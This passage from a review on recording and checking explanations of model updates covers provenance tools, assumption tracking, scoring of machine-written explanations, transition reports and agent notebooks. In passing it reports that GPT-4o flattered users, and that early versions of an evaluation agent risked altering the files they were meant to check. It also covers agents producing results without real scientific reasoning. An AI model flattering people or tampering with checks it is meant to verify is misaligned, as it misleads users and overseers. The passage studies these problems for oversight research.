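Most results of the methods described so far, such as when a behaviour began, are only part of an explanation. In the medical fine-tuning experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues obtained scores for the words in a prompt, a similarity curve across layers, a table of patched replies, labels for features and a ranking of training examples. None of these outputs alone explains why the model stopped recommending urgent care. The explanation is an argument that a person builds from these outputs, and two people could build different ones. Software can save the outputs automatically, but someone has to write down the argument to preserve it.

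A useful record of an explanation contains at least five things:

- the claim, worded so that evidence could contradict it ("the update lowered the share of emergencies in which the model recommends urgent care", rather than "the update made the model reckless")
- the states compared, with the prompts, settings and seeds, so that nobody mistakes an edited system prompt for retraining
- the evidence, with each item marked as a correlation or as the result of an intervention
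- the alternatives rejected, and the result that ruled out each one
- the confidence in the claim, and what would lower it

### Findings as cards in explAIner

Spinner and colleagues turned part of their framework of model states and explainers into software, which is also called explAIner. It adds four dashboards to TensorBoard, a widely used tool for inspecting neural networks:

- Understanding displays the network as a graph, and clicking on a part opens a short article about it.
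- Diagnosis offers a toolbox of explainers. Some, such as LIME, treat the model as a whole, while others plot the values at one point in the network. Each result appears on a card, with a second card on how the method works and how to read it.
- Refinement recommends changes to the model, using rules of thumb, the network's layout and earlier findings.
- Reporting gathers the saved results, which the user can arrange, annotate and export.

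A provenance bar runs across all four dashboards. The user saves interesting results to it as cards and adds notes. Spinner and colleagues let the user choose what to save, instead of logging every step automatically, so that the bar would hold only important findings. This keeps the record short, but failed ideas will probably go unrecorded because few people consider them findings.

In the explAIner example, a network misreads a handwritten 7. The user saves two cards from methods that highlight influential pixels, and explAIner then suggests adding convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. After the change, the same two methods highlight the relevant parts of the digit. The five cards give a clear reason for the decision, but they are weak evidence that focusing on the wrong pixels caused the error, because they cover a single image and convolutional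 layers tend to improve image recognition anyway.

The framework also lists eight mechanisms for monitoring and steering the whole process. The software implements some of them:

| Mechanism | Purpose | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracking | Record the user's path through the analysis | Provenance bar |
| Reporting and trust building | Justify decisions and communicate results | Provenance bar and reporting dashboard |
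| Comparative analytics | Compare model states and choose between them | Partly, through cards in the reporting dashboard |
| Explanation strategies | Guide the user and choose suitable forms of explanation | Partly, for example by marking unusual parts of the graph |
| Model quality monitoring | Track accuracy, bias and uncertainty across states | Partly, through performance metrics on request |
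| Data shift scoring | Detect changes in the data | Planned |
| Search space exploration | Try out possible changes before applying them | Planned |
| Knowledge generation | Help users learn about the model, and models learn from users | A goal of the whole system, with no component of its own |

Nine people tried the system in sessions of about an hour, thinking aloud while a member of the research team sat with them. Two were new to machine learning, two used models in their work and five developed them. They examined a simple and a complex network, both trained to recognize handwritten digits.

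All nine participants liked the provenance and reporting features and said they would use them to communicate results. The developers wanted to exchange findings with colleagues, while the others wanted to justify their decisions. Participants asked for annotation tools, more export formats and layouts, and different reports for colleagues and stakeholders. One of the most common requests was for a view that compares models directly, so the cards had not met that need. Some participants did not trust the explainers' results, and half considered the system too complex for beginners.

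Another suggestion was to let people restore a saved exploration or reproduce someone else's. A colleague could then return to the point where they would have made a different choice, which a report does not allow. The study recorded what people thought of the system during one session, but it did not test whether the cards helped anyone find a mistake in another person's reasoning.

### From examples to tested beliefs

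explAIner's cards hold findings, and a person still has to turn findings into beliefs about the model. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *What Did My AI Learn?*, describe how data scientists do this, drawing on the same idea of sensemaking that Kaur and colleagues applied to explanations. Their account has four steps. Suppose a data scientist is choosing between two models that write captions for photographs:

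1. They collect inputs and outputs, such as both models' captions for 200 photographs.
2. They group these into schemas, or recurring patterns. Several of the second model's mistakes might involve kitchens.
3. They form a hypothesis, for example that the second model calls anyone in a kitchen a woman.
4. They assess it, perhaps by collecting new photographs of men cooking.

Cabrera and colleagues used this framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with images and text. Its single workflow takes users from collecting examples to testing beliefs. Ten data scientists thought aloud while using it to choose a captioning model. Cabrera and colleagues found that the workflow reflected how the participants thought and let them discover and validate various behaviours. However, a tool that matches how people think may not correct their habits, such as the tendency of Gamut's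 users to seek confirmation.

The same steps also suit a comparison of many models. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that runs several models on the same inputs and automatically groups the inputs by how the models' predictions match. One group might contain every input that only the new version gets wrong. Because the program has done the second step, the person can go straight to asking what those inputs have in common.

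Deblinder, an older tool described in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), has a panel in which developers attach failure reports and test cases to each hypothesis about a fault. All the participants in its study found the panel useful, but some wished they could reuse a case under a second hypothesis. This matters for explaining updates because one result often supports two rival explanations. If a tool files the result under only one of them, that explanation looks better supported than it is. In *Designing for Friction* (2026), Mohammadzadeh describes a looser arrangement in which people move and group cards on a canvas, each with an image and its caption, and add sticky notes with observations and hypotheses.

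The tool people use also affects what they conclude. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 people looked for gender bias in a captioning model, each using one of three interfaces. Those who could mask parts of an image tested which visual details changed the caption, while those who could filter the captions noticed broader differences in how the model described men and women. Two auditors of the same model could therefore write different explanations in good faith, so a record should include the tool as well as the data.

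### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Every explanation also depends on assumptions, and people rarely record these well. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers. Some of their organisations required a separate section for assumptions in design documents, while others left people to mention them in change logs. A couple of interviewees had used dedicated assumption trackers. One said that these mostly hold a simple description of each assumption and the name of whoever has to deal with it, with little about why the team made it.

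Many interviewees said that people forget assumptions they don't write down at the time. Even writing them down may not be enough. One technical lead described rewriting an assumption several times to make it clear and concise, but said they later "would forget what I had in mind". Teams also tended to look for assumptions only after a surprise, so an explanation that matches what everyone expected often goes unchecked. Another technical lead's team took some things for granted until a model did suspiciously well, and only then checked whether the answers had leaked into its input data.

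To make assumptions easier to examine, Mothilal and colleagues treat each one as a premise that supports a target, which is what someone is trying to achieve or conclude. They then ask what the person assumes about the meaning of the target, about the choice of action, and about how that action achieves the target. In their example, from the documentation of Google's PaLM 2 language model, the developers were asked whether they had prioritised any groups or perspectives when choosing annotators, and they answered "No." If the target was inclusive hiring, their answer depends on assumptions about what inclusion means, whether doing nothing is better than adjusting the share of each group, and whether a process that prioritises nobody produces an inclusive group.

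The same questions can expose the assumptions behind a comparison of two states. In the medical experiment, the goal is to show that the update made the model less likely to send people for urgent care.

| What the assumption concerns | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The meaning of the target | Urgent care is the right advice for all 93 prompts |
| The choice of action | Searching replies for fixed phrases is a better measure than asking an LLM judge |
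| How the action achieves the target | Fewer matches on these prompts mean that real users would get less urgent advice |

Any of these could be false even if the others are true. Mothilal and colleagues derived the framework from their interviews, so the interviews do not test whether it helps teams catch more errors.

### Saving enough to rebuild a result

A colleague who doubts an assumption needs the data and settings to test it. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) treat this as a software engineering problem. A customer can require a model to be interpretable, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it is. The researchers replace the requirement with a list of things the development software must save, which an engineer can check one by one.

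For a simple linear regression, the list is the training and test data, the data preparation steps and the fitted line. The researchers checked that this was enough by following their own record in Microsoft Excel. They removed empty entries, standardised the input variable, fitted a line and got the same function as the original code. For a classifier whose workings they could not reproduce this way, they also saved the chosen input variables and a set of counterfactuals.

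They recorded all this with yProv4ML, a programming library that follows the web standard PROV-O. The standard describes a history in terms of entities (such as a dataset or a model), activities (such as a training run) and agents (such as the engineer who started the run). The researchers chose the library because popular tools such as MLflow track versions and settings but have no place to record some details, such as how someone prepared the data.

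This kind of record can reveal that more changed between two states of a model than the team intended. If the graph shows that an engineer also changed the data-cleaning script before fine-tuning, the new training examples are no longer the only possible cause of a difference in behavior. But provenance helps much less with interpreting a language model than with interpreting a regression line, which anyone can read. Even if OpenAI saved every training example, setting and parameter of GPT-4o, the files alone would not explain why it flattered people. Vonderhaar and colleagues show how to make an explanation checkable, but someone still has to produce the explanation.

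### Judging machine-written explanations in bulk

Methods for comparing models can produce thousands of feature labels and written hypotheses, too many for people to check one by one. Teams therefore score them automatically, and then need to know whether those scores are reliable. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) studies this problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and explain their answers. In interviews with nine researchers and practitioners, those from industry said they almost always relied on automated judges. One said they checked only a sample, which was "not very satisfactory".

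ExCritique displays three scores for each explanation, all between 0 and 1:

- For visual fidelity, one program turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions, and a second model answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.
- For contrastiveness, a program hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation, and a language model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option. If $p_a$ is the support for option $a$ and $\hat a$ is the answer the model gave, the score is $p_{\hat a} / \sum_a p_a$.
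- Concept attribution is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

The scores can mislead. When asked about the relationship between a cow and a sheep, the model answered that they are symbiotic, but the correct answer was that they compete. Its explanation mentioned both animals, so it got a perfect 1 for concept attribution. The text supported symbiosis at 0.915 and competition at 0.995, which gives a contrastiveness score of $0.915/(0.915 + 0.995) \approx 0.48$. Visual fidelity was only 0.33, partly because no single photograph can confirm a claim about how animals relate to each other. In another case, the model wrongly judged two solutions to be equally concentrated, but its explanation scored a perfect 1 for contrastiveness because that score measures how firmly the text supports the model's answer, whether or not the answer is right.

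ExCritique lets people filter explanations by selecting a range on each score, for example high contrastiveness and low visual fidelity, and then open the evidence behind any explanation. Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style alternative containing the same information. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, a difference of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). They also felt they understood the explanations and scores better with ExCritique. Their ratings of efficiency and of trust in the scores did not differ significantly between the two tools.

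This is encouraging but weak evidence. The interval barely excludes zero, and Hossain and colleagues counted the problems participants suspected but did not independently check that they were real. The approach would be easy to adapt to model diffing. An auditor could filter for features whose labels score well but whose steering tests had no effect, and read those first.

### A report for each update

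Ciaperoni and colleagues propose documenting a whole update in a transition report. Their sample report for the medical fine-tuning identifies the two states and the training between them, gives the measured behavioural shift and describes where the states differ internally. It then lists the causal tests and controls, a possible remedy, links to the data and code, the limits of each claim, the open questions and the laws to which the evidence may be relevant.

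Ciaperoni and colleagues imagine three uses for the report. A release committee could hold back the update until someone repairs it. If the company had already released the update, engineers could use the report to investigate a complaint. An outside auditor could use it to review a substantial change to the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, the fall of 18.3 points might help show that such a change had taken place, but the law sets no numerical threshold. Ciaperoni and colleagues stress that such a report does not establish legal compliance.

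The section on open questions is especially useful. In it, the researchers say that nobody knows when the behaviour changed or whether it changed gradually, because they did not examine checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning. They recommend finding out before the next release. The sample also separates correlations, such as the similarity scores, from the results of patching and steering. But it has no section for explanations that the researchers considered and dropped, or for changes to the report.

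### A claim revised after a failed check

A test of alarming wording by Ciaperoni and colleagues shows why both would be useful. They added an alarming phrase to descriptions of emergencies and compared the responses of Llama-3.1-8B, its bad-advice version and a placebo fine-tuned on creative writing. The table shows how a team could have recorded the claim before and after the comparison with the placebo. The record and its confidence levels are invented, but the results are real.

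| | First version | After the placebo check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training on bad medical advice made the model insensitive to alarming wording | The phrase had a clear effect only on the original model, for reasons not yet known |
| States compared | Original and bad-advice model | Original, bad-advice model and placebo |
| Evidence | The phrase raised the original's urgent-care rate (interval 2.2 to 17.2 points) but hardly moved the bad-advice model's (2.2% to 3.2%) | The placebo showed no clear rise either (interval −4.3 to 12.9 points) |
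| Alternatives | Fine-tuning of any kind might do this: untested | Fine-tuning of any kind: still possible. Chance: still possible, because the placebo's interval overlaps the original's |
| Confidence in the first claim | 80% | 57% |

The confidence falls without reaching zero because the check was a weak one. Suppose the team had estimated in advance how likely the placebo was to show no clear rise. If bad advice really was the cause, the placebo should have responded to the phrase as the original did, but with only 93 prompts the test might miss this 30% of the time. If fine-tuning in general was the cause, the placebo would show no clear rise 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence is

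$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.57.$$

Writing down the two estimates before the check prevents the team from deciding afterwards that the result was what they had expected all along.

Another question for the record is whether "insensitive" refers to the absolute or the relative change in urgent-care recommendations. Without the phrase, the bad-advice model recommended urgent care on only 2 of the 93 prompts, and the placebo on 45. Adding the phrase produced one more recommendation from the bad-advice model and four more from the placebo. The bad-advice model therefore responded less in percentage points but more relative to its starting rate. A larger set of prompts would help, as would a placebo trained on good medical advice.

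The team should also keep the first version, because anyone who later compares only the original and the bad-advice model will find the same striking difference. They can then read in the old entry why the team stopped relying on it.

### Notebooks kept by AI agents

AI agents that do interpretability research have started to keep records of this kind. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) must write a plan before it runs any code, stating what it will observe, what result it expects and how it would interpret that result. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) must propose two to five hypotheses that could explain each new result, which makes it harder to settle on the first plausible one. InterpAgent, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*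 (2026), saves the tables, charts and other results of its feature searches in timestamped folders.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that also organises the revisions. One agent proposes hypotheses, a second runs experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks whether the experiments are valid and the conclusions robust. A fourth combines this feedback with a separate review by GPT-5.4, then sends faulty hypotheses back to the first agent and faulty experiments back to the second. This distinction is useful to people too, since a failed check may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or only that the experiment was faulty.

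The fullest instructions for a notebook come from a neuroscience task in *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of scientific discovery. Agents have to explain how the activity of a population of neurons shapes the activity of a single one. They must keep a laboratory notebook for the researchers who will continue the work, and report the evidence that led them to reject competing explanations. They are also asked to report surprising findings, even those that play no part in the final explanation.

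There is little evidence so far that such records improve the explanations. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested this by telling agents to record each finding with its conditions, its evidence and what might disprove it, and to reread these records before giving a final answer. The results were mixed. With OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the hypotheses became more accurate about which responses would stay the same but less accurate about which would rise or fall. The study concludes that records help an agent retain findings during a long analysis but cannot make up for evidence it overlooked.

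A long notebook may also contain little reasoning. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) labels the steps in an agent's log as hypotheses, tests, evidence or routine operations such as copying files. A reviewer can then see whether the agent tested its hypothesis and whether it revised it when the evidence contradicted it.

### Whether tidy reports make weak explanations persuasive

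A well-organised report can make a weak explanation seem more credible than it is, a risk illustrated by the false charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing quality scores beside explanations affected whether people believed a model's answers. Showing unreliable scores could therefore make people's judgements worse.

The sample transition report has this problem in places. It describes recovery from patching as "specific and bidirectional", although the patch also moved the placebo's urgent-care rate close to the original model's. Its section on regulation draws a causal chain with arrows from the fine-tuning to layer 22, then to weaker features for acute symptoms, then to fewer urgent recommendations. The report notes in brackets that the link to the features is only a correlation, but a hurried reader will probably remember the arrows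 instead.

One response is to tie every statement to its evidence. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) describes a system in which analysts write their account sentence by sentence as they explore the data, linking each sentence to supporting charts and open questions. In a study with 20 people, the system encouraged broader exploration and led to more coherent and defensible accounts than an AI assistant that only reacted to requests. Broader exploration is an advantage, but the gain in coherence is less reassuring because a false explanation can also be coherent and persuasive.

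Rerunning the work is a stricter test. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading its report. It uses Scribe, a tool from Goodfire that keeps an agent's code, results and errors together in a notebook. Early versions risked altering the files they were meant to check, so the researchers restricted the agent's access and had a second agent verify the reproduced results. Rerunning the code can expose an invented or accidental result, but not a misreading of genuine results such as the patching results above, which would presumably reproduce perfectly.

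Correcting a misreading takes someone willing to disagree, and a detailed report helps that person more than a short one. Readers can dispute the verdict on patching only because Ciaperoni and colleagues also published the placebo's rates. Without those rates, the verdict would have been just as persuasive and much harder to challenge. Detail helps only if someone reads it, which is far from certain. For example, a lead data scientist interviewed by Mothilal and colleagues treated the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions".

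Most evidence for these tools concerns whether people like them, flag more suspicious cases or write more defensible accounts. Model organisms would allow a more direct test. Researchers could write true and false explanations of the same fine-tune, give some reviewers a polished summary and others the full record, including failed checks, and count how many false explanations each group accepts.
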